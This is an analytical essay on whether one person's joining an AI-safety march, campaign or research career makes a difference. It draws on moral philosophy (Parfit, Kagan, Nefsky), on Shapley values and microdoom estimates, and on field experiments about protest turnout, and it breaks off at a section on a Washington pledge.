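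Now suppose past marches point to a turnout of about 10,000 with little uncertainty, modelled as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000. The threshold of 100,000 is then 90 standard deviations away. Written as a decimal, the chance that exactly 99,999 others turn up has more than 1,700 zeros after the point. Even multiplied by 8 billion lives, the expected benefit is too small to justify paying a bus fare to attend.

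| What the person expects the turnout to be | Pivotal probability | Expected lives saved by joining |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 50,000 to 150,000, all equally likely | 1 in 100,000 | 80 |
| About 100,000, give or take 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 3,200 |
| About 10,000, give or take 1,000 | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| About 10,000, but with a 1% chance that the forecast is worthless and anything up to 200,000 is equally likely | 1 in 20 million | 0.4 |

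A reliable forecast therefore makes one more person matter much more if the forecast is at the threshold, and not at all if it is far away. The last row probably describes a small campaign most realistically. A bell curve is unreliable 90 standard deviations from its centre, because the forecast itself may be wrong. Extrapolating from PauseAI UK's earlier marches would not have predicted its rush of sign-ups in September 2026. Once a person allows for such surprises, nearly all the expected value of joining comes from them, so the estimate depends on a number (here 1%) that is more or less a guess.

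Uncertainty about the threshold has the same effect as uncertainty about the turnout. If a march will certainly draw 10,000 people, but the number needed to move the government is equally likely to be anything up to a million, one more marcher has a 1 in a million chance of tipping it, which is worth eight lives. There may also be no sharp threshold, and ministers may become slightly more willing to sign a treaty with each extra thousand marchers. In that case no single marcher is identifiably pivotal, but the same calculation applies because each still adds a small amount to the chance of a treaty.

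If a treaty requires a hundred thousand marchers, a sympathiser is right to think that joining a London march of about a thousand will not secure it that day.

### Whether tiny chances count

Many people accept this arithmetic but feel that it is silly to act on a chance of 1 in 100,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this feeling was a mistake. In *Correspondence* (Parfit 1981), a two-page letter to a philosophy journal, he answered writers who held that someone trying to do the most good should ignore tiny chances, and so has no reason to vote or to support a revolutionary movement. He took an estimate that one voter in an American presidential election has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding it. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice what the average American would gain if that candidate won. Voting was worthwhile if that gain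 was more than half of what the voter gave up to vote, and Parfit thought one had to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that it was.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) makes the same argument in a chapter on five mistakes in moral mathematics. It may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer who ignored the same chance of killing a million people would be dangerous. If each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, engineers who ignore such chances will fairly soon have one.

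Two of the other mistakes concern effects that are certain but too small to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand thirsty, wounded men in a desert and a thousand altruists who each have a pint of water. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. Anyone who ignores imperceptible benefits has to conclude that the altruists have no reason to pour in their water, which is plainly wrong.

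It is also a mistake to look only at single acts and ignore what a group does together. Suppose it takes four people standing on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners, and five stand on it. Together they save a hundred lives, even though none of the five makes a difference individually, because the other four would have been enough.

The first of the five mistakes in Parfit's chapter is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves, which can overstate what one person adds. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of five people who save 25 lives when four of them would have sufficed. The fifth person should obviously leave if they could save someone else who will otherwise die, but on the equal-share view they are right to stay, because their share is five lives. An organiser makes the same error by dividing a movement's achievements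 by its membership and telling a recruit that the result is what they would add.

Kagan extends Parfit's point about small chances from elections to everyday life. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer has only a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, but each order means 25 more chickens suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering. Whether a customer actually makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on who buys the 25th chicken. If the butcher sells 67, he would have ordered two crates even if any one customer had stayed at home, so no single customer made a difference. If he sells exactly 50, every customer made a difference, because he would have ordered only one crate without them. Likewise, if a march needs 100,000 people to win a treaty and exactly 100,000 come, every marcher made the difference,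 not just the last to arrive.

Kagan concludes that in cases like this the expected effect of one act is roughly the average effect of all of them. This holds in the march example, where the average is also 80 lives per marcher (a treaty worth 8 million expected lives, divided by 100,000 marchers). But the match depends partly on the range of turnouts chosen. If the turnout were equally likely to be anywhere from 90,000 to 110,000, joining would be worth 400 expected lives, five times the average.

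Kagan goes further and denies that there can be cases like the water cart, where each act has an effect too small to perceive. If a thousand switches together take a man from no pain to agony, and he answers "no" at the start and "yes" at the end when asked if he is in pain, then his answer must change at some switch. That switch makes a perceptible difference, so the problem is again one of acts that each have a small chance of making a difference.

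### Buffers

This reasoning fails for the predictable march of 10,000. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. He prints 20,000 every month, has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 every month for years, and sells the rest to a neighbour as stove fuel. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. Crossing this threshold would produce 5,000 extra shirts, so a purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of tipping the total past 18,000 to cause one extra shirt in expectation. Given his sales record, the real chance is much smaller.

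The 2,000 sales between Richard's best month and his threshold are a buffer, and Budolfson thinks that real supply chains are full of them. For example, supermarkets send out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers absorb a bad market by feeding their cattle less. A buffer's reliability matters more than its size, since a small one that is always there can absorb a single customer's choice as well as a large one. Budolfson objects to the assumption that one of *n* people has a 1 in *n* chance of making the difference. That would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing else, but people usually know quite a lot.

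Kagan had already accepted the principle. He wrote that if a caller with perfect information told him exactly 66 other chickens would sell that day, he could buy one without causing any to suffer. The disagreement is about how often people have anything like that information. Budolfson is surely right about Richard, and probably right about beef. A political campaign is a harder case because nobody has a record of which marches produced a treaty on AI and which didn't, whereas Richard has years of monthly sales figures. Budolfson mentions a dispute over whether voters know enough about a candidate's lead for the buffer argument to work in elections. In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye regards expected consequences as a convincing reason to vote for climate policies, even though one vote will almost certainly change nothing.

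Some political decisions, however, are clearly not close. If 30 American senators support a treaty that needs 67, a letter that wins over one more will not get it ratified. A sympathiser who points this out is being realistic. The organiser's best reply is to find a decision that is close, such as a committee vote on an amendment that is two votes short.

### Helping without making the difference

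If the sceptic is right that one more person will not change the result, and the same is true of everyone, it seems that nobody has a reason to act. *What Is the Point of Helping?* explains that a group of people who all follow their reasons will then together bring about the disaster. Nefsky (2016) argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that even if an act makes no difference, it does not follow that it does no good. Many people who vote for a candidate think that their vote does something towards victory, even though they don't expect it to decide the result, and Nefsky thinks they are right.

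On this view, an act can help as long as the outcome could still fail partly because too few people act, and could still succeed partly because enough do. This excludes some acts that are part of the cause. Suppose passengers use buckets to bail out a sinking ship whose pumps are certain to switch on in time. Their bailing may be what keeps the ship afloat, but it doesn't help, because the ship was never going to sink. Now suppose that winning the treaty takes 100,000 marchers. A marcher helps if turnout could be anywhere from 50,000 to 150,000, but not if only 10,000 others march. Nefsky's view therefore gives someone who is certain that the campaign will lose no reason to join it.

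Nefsky's view also gives little idea of how much a contribution matters. Nefsky allows that the reason to help is stronger when more is at stake, the contribution is larger and the outcome is more open. But for one person among many millions, that reason could easily be too weak to justify giving up a free Saturday. Nefsky makes much the same complaint about expected value.

Recruiters also often answer doubts about impact by telling people to do their part or show solidarity. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that such appeals are not enough on their own. Pouring a pint of water into the cart counts as doing one's part in relieving thirst only if the pint helps to relieve it. And if the point is merely to express concern, the altruist could keep the water and hold up a banner instead. This second objection is weaker against marches,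 where holding up a banner is the contribution, than against appeals for money or letters.

Nefsky's account of duty is more useful to an organiser. On this account, the duty to help in these cases is what Kant called an imperfect duty, which requires people to act often enough over time but not on every occasion. A sympathiser can miss the November march without doing anything wrong, but it would be wrong to miss everything for five years.

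### Who would do it otherwise

Taking a job, unlike joining a march, can keep someone else out. If the person hired for a post in a regulator's AI team had withdrawn, another applicant might have taken it. Counterfactual impact is the outcome with a person's contribution minus the outcome without it, so estimating it for a job means subtracting whatever any replacement would have achieved.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours made this idea popular with the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. Another surgeon would have performed many of them, so the true impact of taking the job is smaller than a hundred lives. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) later withdrew much of the advice that people had drawn from this, because the argument does not establish how much smaller the impact is. An employer may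 leave the post empty if its first choice declines, the first choice is presumably better than the second, and the person who would otherwise have got the job is free to do something useful elsewhere.

Some invented numbers show how much these corrections matter. Suppose the best applicant would do work worth 100 in the regulator's team. If they decline, there is a 20% chance that the post stays empty and an 80% chance that it goes to someone who does work worth 80. Without the best applicant, the post would produce work worth 64 on average, so their counterfactual impact is 36. If the second candidate would otherwise do work worth 30 elsewhere, that adds 24 (80% of 30), for a total of 60. An applicant who reasons "they'll just hire someone else" would put this total at zero.

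80,000 Hours apologised for discouraging some people from working at high-impact organisations, including its own. It also rejected the excuse that harmful work does no harm if someone else would do it anyway. If an engineer's work at an AI company does a great deal of harm, and a replacement would do half as much, the engineer still adds the other half.

The size of the correction varies by job. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* reports that applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. If that pattern holds generally, places are scarcer than willing people, and a typical applicant may well displace someone almost as good. An experienced civil servant who understands AI probably has far fewer competitors.

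### Dividing the credit

Adding up people's counterfactual impacts can also give strange totals. If a project needs all three of its members, each can claim 100% of the result, for a total of 300%. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and their total is zero because each would have done it without the other. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) discusses both cases and recommends a measure from cooperative game theory instead.

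A person's Shapley value is the amount their arrival adds to what a group can achieve, averaged over every order in which the members could arrive one at a time. Three people can arrive in six orders. If a project needs all three, only the last arrival adds anything, and each person comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. Newton and Leibniz could each have invented calculus alone, so whoever arrives first gets all the credit, and each gets half on average. The shares always add up to what the group achieved.

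The measure also works for jobs. Suppose an organisation has one post worth 100 and three equally good applicants. If the four arrive in random order, the organisation adds 100 unless it arrives first, which happens a quarter of the time, so its share is 75. Each applicant's share is a little over 8. A counterfactual calculation would give the organisation 100 and each applicant nothing.

In the march example, where 100,000 people win a treaty worth 8 million expected lives, the two measures come apart as follows.

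| Turnout | Counterfactual impact of each marcher | Shapley value of each marcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 8 million lives | 80 lives |
| 150,000 | 0 | about 53 lives |

Most people would find the right-hand column fairer. It seems wrong to tell 150,000 people who have just won a treaty that none of them had any impact. Sempere also argues that using Shapley values leads to better decisions. In one example, twenty people can either all join a project that needs every one of them and is worth 100, or each carry out a project of their own worth 10. Someone maximising counterfactual impact would join, because the full 100 depends on their taking part. If all twenty do this, they produce 100 in total instead of 200. The Shapley value of joining is only 5, so people who go by it choose their own projects, which are worth 10 each.

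But they choose correctly because they are all still deciding. In another of Sempere's examples, a large project costs $2,000 and is worth 15, while two small ones cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 each. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each and do best by funding the two small projects. But if Bob has already put his money into the large one, Alice can either complete it and produce 15 or fund a small one and produce 10. Her Shapley value from completing it is only 7.5, so if she uses that to decide, she funds the small project and Bob's money is wasted. Shapley values have the same fault in Kagan's rescue example. When five people save 25 lives and four would have been enough, each has a Shapley value of five lives, but the fifth person should still leave and save someone else.

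The Shapley value is a good way to divide credit afterwards, and to plan when a group can decide together. A sympathiser choosing what to do on Saturday, when everyone else has already made plans, needs to estimate the counterfactual, which is how the outcome would differ depending on their own choice.

### Counting in log odds

Some people who work on AI risk think humanity will probably not survive, whatever they do. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that they measure their work by how much it improves the odds of survival, on a logarithmic scale, rather than by whether it will save the world. He called this approach "death with dignity".

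If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the odds always adds one bit, but the gain in probability depends on the starting odds. Doubling odds of 1:99 to 2:99 raises the chance of survival from 1% to just under 2%, a gain of about one percentage point. Doubling odds of 1:1 to 2:1 raises it from 50% to 67%, a gain of about 17 points.

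*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* presents Yudkowsky's proposal as a way to stay motivated. Someone who thinks survival unlikely and struggles to keep working can try to change their psychology, their beliefs or their goal. Changing psychology is difficult and choosing to believe in better odds is self-deception, so Yudkowsky proposes a goal on which a person can make progress even in a world that is probably lost. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the scale for the sake of argument but finds the slogan depressing and doubts it would help anyone do good work. He takes his alternative from card games, where a losing player plays for the few cards that could still win.

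A better reason to use the scale than morale is that it gives equal credit for equally good work. Suppose seven groups each double the odds of survival, starting from 1:99. The final odds are 128:99, a 56% chance. The first group added one percentage point and the seventh added 17, though they would have swapped scores if they had acted in the opposite order. Measured in bits, each group added one. Someone who works on a nearly hopeless problem can fairly say that later successes would be worth much less without their work.

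But that is true only if the later successes come. If they don't, one bit at 1:99 adds about one percentage point to the chance of survival, and half a bit at even odds adds nearly nine. For someone with a fixed opinion about the odds, bits and percentage points rank two certain improvements in the same order. Bits can mislead that person when they weigh the work against something not measured in bits, such as their health, their children or a different cause, because one bit seems like the same achievement whether it adds one percentage point or 17.

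The log-odds scale also doesn't encourage someone who thinks the campaign doesn't need them. At even odds, raising the chance of success by 1 in 100 million adds about 0.00000006 bits. Log odds can encourage people who doubt that the group will win, but one marcher's contribution among 100,000 looks as small in bits as in any other unit.

### Published estimates for AI safety work

Estimates of one person's contribution to AI safety come from models, because there is no good way to measure it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of possible methods, rates randomised trials as "Impossible" and Shapley values as "Even more impossible". It describes a direct estimate of the reduction in risk as feasible "with effort".

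The handiest unit is the microdoom, a reduction of one in a million in the probability of an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 of the people now alive in expectation. Three simple models from 2023 give these results:

| Model | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 350 people work on AI safety; a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 microdooms for one more career |
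| Unequal talent | The existing 350 cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 microdooms for the median worker, 286 on average |
| Straight line | Growing from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points | 10 microdooms for one more career |

In the first model, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so an extra worker cuts the risk by about 20% ÷ (11.5 × 350), or 49 microdooms. Here 20% is the number of percentage points by which a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk, 11.5 is the natural logarithm of 100,000, and 350 is the number of people in the field in 2023. The 20% and the 350 are both open to doubt. The result is proportional to the 20%, which is a guess. If a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by only 0.2 points, one career would avert half a microdoom. The result is also inversely proportional to the size of the field, so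 if the field is ten times as large as in 2023, one career would avert about 5 microdooms.

The average of 286 in the second model has a more basic fault. It is 10% divided by 350, an equal share of the total, so Parfit's and Kagan's objection to equal shares applies to it. It describes how much credit existing workers might deserve, not what a newcomer would add. Even as a division of credit it misleads most readers, because a few exceptional people raise it above the figure for nine workers in ten.

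None of the three models allows for work that does harm. In the discussion of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, one reader quotes the worry that well-meant warnings about AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up the whole field. If a person thinks there is a 30% chance that their work will do as much harm as the good they hope for, their expected impact falls from 49 microdooms to about 20, and at 50% it falls to zero.

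The online calculator from *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* makes its guesswork more explicit than most. It sets one input at 30% and labels this "a judgment call, not a derivation of anything". It also counts future generations, discounted for the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity first. The choice to count them can outweigh all the others. The calculator cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If those were the only risk, a steady population with 80-year lifespans implies at least 1.4 trillion future people, 175 times as many as are alive now. Someone who counts them equally can multiply every figure in this section by 175 without any new evidence about marches or research.

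Estimates for campaigners also need the chance that a campaign changes a law and the effect of that law on the risk. Both figures in the march example are invented. Its 80 lives equal 0.01 microdooms for one day of marching, while a research career averts 49 microdooms over some 9,000 working days, or about 0.005 a day. This doesn't show that people should give up research for marching, because changing the inputs within the range that reasonable people accept could shift the comparison by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

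Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a general reason to distrust such figures in 2011. He argued that an estimate built on guesses should shift a person's prior belief only a little, and rougher guesses should shift it less. If the prior belief and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, the shift can be calculated exactly. When the error is ten times as wide as the prior uncertainty, the person should move about 1% of the way towards the estimate. A sympathiser who hears that a career saves 400,000 lives and remains largely unmoved may therefore be reasoning well.

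It is often safer to use the formula in reverse, to work out what a person would have to believe for taking part to be worthwhile. If a march costs someone $100, they would give $5,000 to save a stranger's life, and they accept that a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, then marching is worthwhile if their chance of tipping the decision is better than 1 in 400 million. They only need to know whether their chance is above or below that threshold. It is well above if the march might surprise everyone by succeeding, but below if the march is certain to fail.

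## How the participation of others changes one's own

When an organiser announces that "thousands are joining", the campaign looks more likely to win, but each additional person looks less necessary.

There is decent evidence that other people's participation can be encouraging. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run around a German national election. People who learned how many had turned out at large climate demonstrations thought the movement was more effective, especially if they were already fairly involved. Their environmental attitudes and voting intentions did not change.

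Economists call decisions to protest strategic complements if people do more when they expect others to do more, and strategic substitutes if they do less. Olson's theory predicts substitutes, but most of the recent economic models of protest have assumed complements. Surveys cannot easily settle the disagreement, because keen activists tend to have activist friends and may therefore overestimate turnout. Researchers have therefore begun to give a randomly chosen share of potential protesters true information about other people's plans and then see who turns up.

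### Students in Hong Kong

*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march of 1 July. These marches had sometimes worked, as in 2003, when the government withdrew a national security bill after about half a million people marched against it. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and asked them to guess what share of the other respondents planned to go, with a small payment for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true share, 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

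The same figure was a pleasant surprise to some students and a disappointment to others, so the researchers analysed the two groups separately. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of marchers:

| Student's earlier guess | Students who did not learn the true figure | Students who learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) |

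Students were less likely to march if they learned that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that fewer did. Combining the groups, the researchers estimate that each percentage point increase in the turnout a student expected from others cut the student's own chance of marching by a little over half a percentage point.

Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the result depends on a few dozen decisions. The difference in the top row is only weakly significant, while the one in the bottom row is much harder to attribute to chance. The obvious biases would have worked against the finding. If students had wanted to please the researchers, or had taken other people's plans as a sign that the march was worthwhile, a higher number should have led more of them to march. Attendance was self-reported, but a separate test suggested that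 the students did not hide their support for Hong Kong's independence, which is far more dangerous to admit than marching.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the pattern. Students may have thought the march needed a certain size to send its message and that a well-attended march would reach that size without them. They also believed the police were more likely to crack down on a large march. Finally, going to a small march is better proof of commitment than going to a large one. The students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends who were more strongly anti-authoritarian than other marchers' friends, so some of them may have marched partly to be seen by those friends.

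The fear of a crackdown hardly applies to a lawful march in London. The other two reasons could well apply there.

### Canvassers and climate strikers

Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, also found free riding in door-to-door canvassing in a democracy, which involves no such danger. They worked with a large Western European party, which emailed its supporters a survey about the campaign in the weeks before a general election. The 1,411 supporters who answered did not know they were in an experiment. A random half learned that 37% of party members planned to canvass, which was more than most had expected (the median guess was 10%).

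The supporters who received this information planned about one day less of canvassing than the others, who planned roughly four days. The party's canvassers recorded every door in a smartphone app, and these records show that the informed group knocked on 13 fewer doors per person, a drop of 38% from an average of 35. About as many people canvassed in both groups, so the drop seems to have come mainly from canvassers doing less.

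The 38% figure is uncertain, since the margin of error on the number of doors just includes zero. The information should also have led people who had guessed above 37% to do more, but that small group appeared to canvass less too, though the estimates are very imprecise. Still, the result held among people who had guessed too low. When the researchers later asked 150 activists how they would respond to news that others were doing more, 35% said they would do less and 18% said they would do more. Most of those who would do less gave free riding as their reason.

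The drop came from supporters with weak ties to the party, such as non-members and people who had never canvassed. Well-connected supporters showed no clear response. This is awkward for recruiters, who most want to reach the loosely attached. The party had been sending its supporters emails such as "Everybody goes from door to door! Participate as well!", which may have discouraged some of them.

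The evidence on climate protest comes from adults who were not committed supporters of any movement. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) recruited people from market research panels in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne two weeks before the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. In the first survey, about a quarter of respondents said they would probably go. Just before the strike, the researchers told a random part of the sample this figure, and afterwards they asked everyone whether they had taken part. Of the 1,510 people who completed all three surveys, 11% had joined the march in their city. Each extra percentage point of turnout that a person expected lowered their own chance of going by 0.67 percentage points on average.

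That effect is very large. Taken literally, it means that someone who lowered their expectation by ten points would become 6.7 points more likely to march, when only 11% of people marched. It is safer to trust the direction than the size, particularly as the final survey took place more than two months after the strike. The direction does match the Hong Kong result, even though this study took place in a different country with a much older and more varied group of people.

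In Universität Hamburg's *Fridays for Future's Decentralized Strategy Motivates More People* (2023), Perino gives several reasons why people may stay at home when they expect a large protest. Some dislike crowds and packed trains, and others expect the march to make their point without them. He advises organisers not to exaggerate the expected turnout, and argues that many local protests can bring out more people than one huge one. AI campaigns should be careful about dividing their supporters in this way. A movement that can fill a square in Cologne has enough people to do it, but one that cannot fill a pavement in San Francisco may only make itself look weak. Irreplaceable's walkout in October 2026 spread a small number of supporters over the whole country.

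### When a bigger crowd attracts people

A second study by Hager's team, *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2022), found that expecting a larger turnout on their own side encouraged some people to take part and discouraged others at the same events. The right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) held marches in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and a left-leaning alliance organised a counter-protest each time. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to find 567 likely supporters of the AfD marches and 897 of the counter-protests. They then showed each person two expert forecasts of turnout, one for each side, and each forecast was either high or low. In Berlin the low forecast was 5,000 and the high forecast was 10,000.

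AfD supporters who saw the high turnout forecast for their own march were 6 percentage points less likely to say they would go, while people on the left who saw the high forecast for theirs were 6 points more likely to say so. Neither side responded to the forecast size of the opposing crowd. These results mostly reflect intentions. The researchers asked people to send photographs of themselves at the protest but received only a few, all from Berlin.

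Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives. Left-wing respondents knew more people who protested and had been to more protests. They were also more likely to find protests fun, which makes sense given that Berlin's nightclubs had organised a procession with electronic music, while the AfD offered speeches. In a later national survey, 43% of Germans said they would praise the counter-protesters, but only 20% would praise the AfD marchers. The researchers had not specified these explanations in advance, and two cities are too few to tell them apart, but they fit the canvassing study, in which strong ties to the party cancelled out free riding.

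Studies of how protest spreads through networks also suggest that people are more likely to take part when others do. Cantoni and colleagues cite research showing that Chilean students were more likely to protest when their peers did, and that the spread of a social network in Russia and of mobile phones in Africa increased turnout. These results are compatible with the Hong Kong experiment because a friend who is going to a march also offers company, reasons to go and information about where it starts, whereas the students in Hong Kong received only a number.

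### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the classic model of complements in 1978. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join. His main example was a riot, but a march works the same way.

In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts marching alone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one marcher and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with a threshold of 2 to join. This continues until all 100 are marching.

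If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still goes out, but nobody is willing to join a single marcher, so the march ends with one participant. The two groups are nearly identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51. An observer who saw only the outcomes would probably describe the first group as a hundred radicals and the second as one eccentric among people who didn't care.

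In the second group, one more person is enough to bring out everyone. If either of the two people with a threshold of 2 decides to go regardless, there are two marchers, so the other joins them and the rest follow as before. Turnout rises from 1 to 100. This result is hopeful for a sympathiser who doubts their own impact, because an early participant can bring in people who would never have come first. But people can't see each other's thresholds, and the same decision would bring in no one else if all the others needed at least ten companions.

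The spread of thresholds matters as well as the average. Granovetter considered thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, only about four people in a hundred join. With a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone does, because slightly more people have thresholds low enough to keep the process going. A campaign that has stayed small for years may therefore be close to rapid growth or far from it, and polls of average opinion cannot show which.

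A participant in a 2026 American march about AI had much the same thought while passing a San Francisco park that held far more people than the march. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, the participant asks, "How do we get the audience to start dancing?" The comparison may be a little optimistic, since some people in a park would not join a march about AI however many others did.

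The model also leaves out the people in the experiments who stay away when they expect a large crowd. A more realistic sympathiser might have both a lower and an upper limit, and would feel foolish marching with 50 others, go gladly with 5,000 and leave it to everyone else at 500,000. Unless they live nearby, people also cannot wait to see how many others have joined a march before deciding whether to go. They have to respond to a forecast or to the previous march, so a cascade is more likely to run from one event to the next than within a single afternoon.

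### Hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody. In his 1991 article *Now Out of Never*, he argued that people who hate a government may pretend to support it because honesty is dangerous, even though most people dislike lying about what they believe. As open opposition grows, speaking honestly becomes safer, and each person has some point at which it becomes the better choice.

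Because people hide their real views, they misjudge one another's. Each secret opponent sees apparent supporters all around and concludes that opposition is hopeless. A small event can then bring a few people into the open, which makes it safer for others to follow. East Germans held weeks of small, regular demonstrations before the enormous ones that preceded the fall of the Berlin Wall. Kuran cites a later survey in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and 5% said they had expected it.

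Members of the public in Britain or America risk very little by admitting that they worry about AI, except perhaps looking eccentric. Kuran's account fits employees of AI companies better, because they may fear for their careers and may not know how many colleagues share their doubts. The public statements by staff at Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 might have been the start of such a cascade, but people who speak out in the same month may all be reacting to the same news rather than to one another.

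People can misjudge what others think even when nobody is hiding anything. In a 2022 study by the psychologists Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber, 66–80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but the average guess was only 37–43%. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in surveys of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. About 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43% of their compatriots were.

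The same may well be true of AI. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 77% of American voters agreed that AI must stay under human control, and 69% agreed with the campaign's statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). A campaign's own poll probably overstates support. To find out whether people underestimate that support, a pollster would also have to ask them what share of other people would agree.

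An organiser should distinguish between beliefs about how many people are concerned and beliefs about how many will turn out, because people can underestimate one and overestimate the other. The Hong Kong students guessed on average that 14% of their fellow respondents would march, and 3% did. The German adults guessed 25%, and 11% did. If sympathisers think that few people share their worry but plenty will march, it would be encouraging for them to learn that most of the public agrees with them and that the march is short of people.

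### Which response to expect

The experiments and the threshold model are easier to reconcile once it is clear that the same person may respond differently in different situations.

| Situation | Likely response to news that more people are coming | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd already looks big enough | People do less | The march seems to need them less |
| The crowd looks far too small | People do more | Success comes within reach, and nobody wants to stand in an empty square |
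| Police tolerate small protests but break up large ones | People do less | A bigger crowd is more dangerous |
| Police punish protests of any size | People do more | Each person is safer in a bigger crowd |
| Sympathisers have few ties to the movement | People do less | Nobody will miss them |
| Sympathisers have friends in the movement and enjoy its events | People do more | A bigger event is better company |

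The first two rows follow from the pivotal probability. If a march needs 100,000 people and forecasts are typically wrong by 20,000, raising the expected turnout from 40,000 to 100,000 makes one marcher about 90 times as likely to tip the outcome. Raising it further to 140,000 cuts that chance to about a seventh. Cantoni and colleagues accept that the effect they found could change sign at another level of turnout. They expect turnout decisions to be substitutes mainly in long-running movements in places that tolerate some dissent, and complements in one-off uprisings that will either topple a dictator or fail completely.

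By those standards, the AI campaigns look like a case for substitutes, since they are lawful and hold one march after another, and most of the people who signed up with PauseAI UK in September 2026 were new and presumably had few friends in the group. But the largest London march drew only about a thousand people, so hardly anyone can have stayed at home because they thought enough others were going. Every march in the experiments was larger, except possibly the AfD's in Erfurt, which drew roughly a thousand. The Hong Kong researchers warned in an earlier version of their paper, *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* (2017), that an early movement led by a committed core may work very differently from a mass movement.

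News of growth therefore probably still helps AI campaigns in December 2026, but it will help less if they succeed. Exaggerating turnout is unwise for a campaign of any size, because it can persuade loosely attached people that they aren't needed at the march, and those who come anyway will see the real crowd.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only once a stated number of others have promised the same. An organiser sets the number and collects the promises. The aim is to get the benefits of a large crowd without asking anyone to act first.

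Economists have studied the idea mainly for contributions of money, under the name of assurance contracts. For example, ten supporters might want to place a newspaper advertisement that costs £900 and is worth £100 to each of them. Each offers £90, on condition that everybody gets a refund if the total falls short. The refund removes the risk of losing £90, which might otherwise deter a supporter who distrusts the others. Free riding doesn't pay either, because all ten offers are needed and anyone who withdraws saves £90 but loses an advertisement worth £100 to them.

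This can still fail if all ten expect the others to offer nothing, because then nobody has a reason to offer £90. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman argued in 1989 that sufficiently rational people should avoid this kind of failure, so that a group with a refund rule pays for such a good whenever it is worth the cost. But their proof assumes that people know how much the good is worth to one another, which ten friends might know but 100,000 strangers don't.

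Alexander Tabarrok proposed a more practical remedy in 1998. In his dominant assurance contract, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short. If the bonus is £5, a supporter who pledges gains £5 when the others fall short and £10 when they all pledge, so pledging is the better choice either way. This holds only if all ten pledges are needed. If nine would pay for the advertisement, someone who expects the other nine to pledge does better by keeping their money.

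A bonus would be hard to use for a march. If the organisers promised $10 to each person who pledged and the count stopped just short of 100,000, they would owe nearly a million dollars. The offer would also attract people who wanted the $10 but didn't intend to march.

### The pledge to march in Washington

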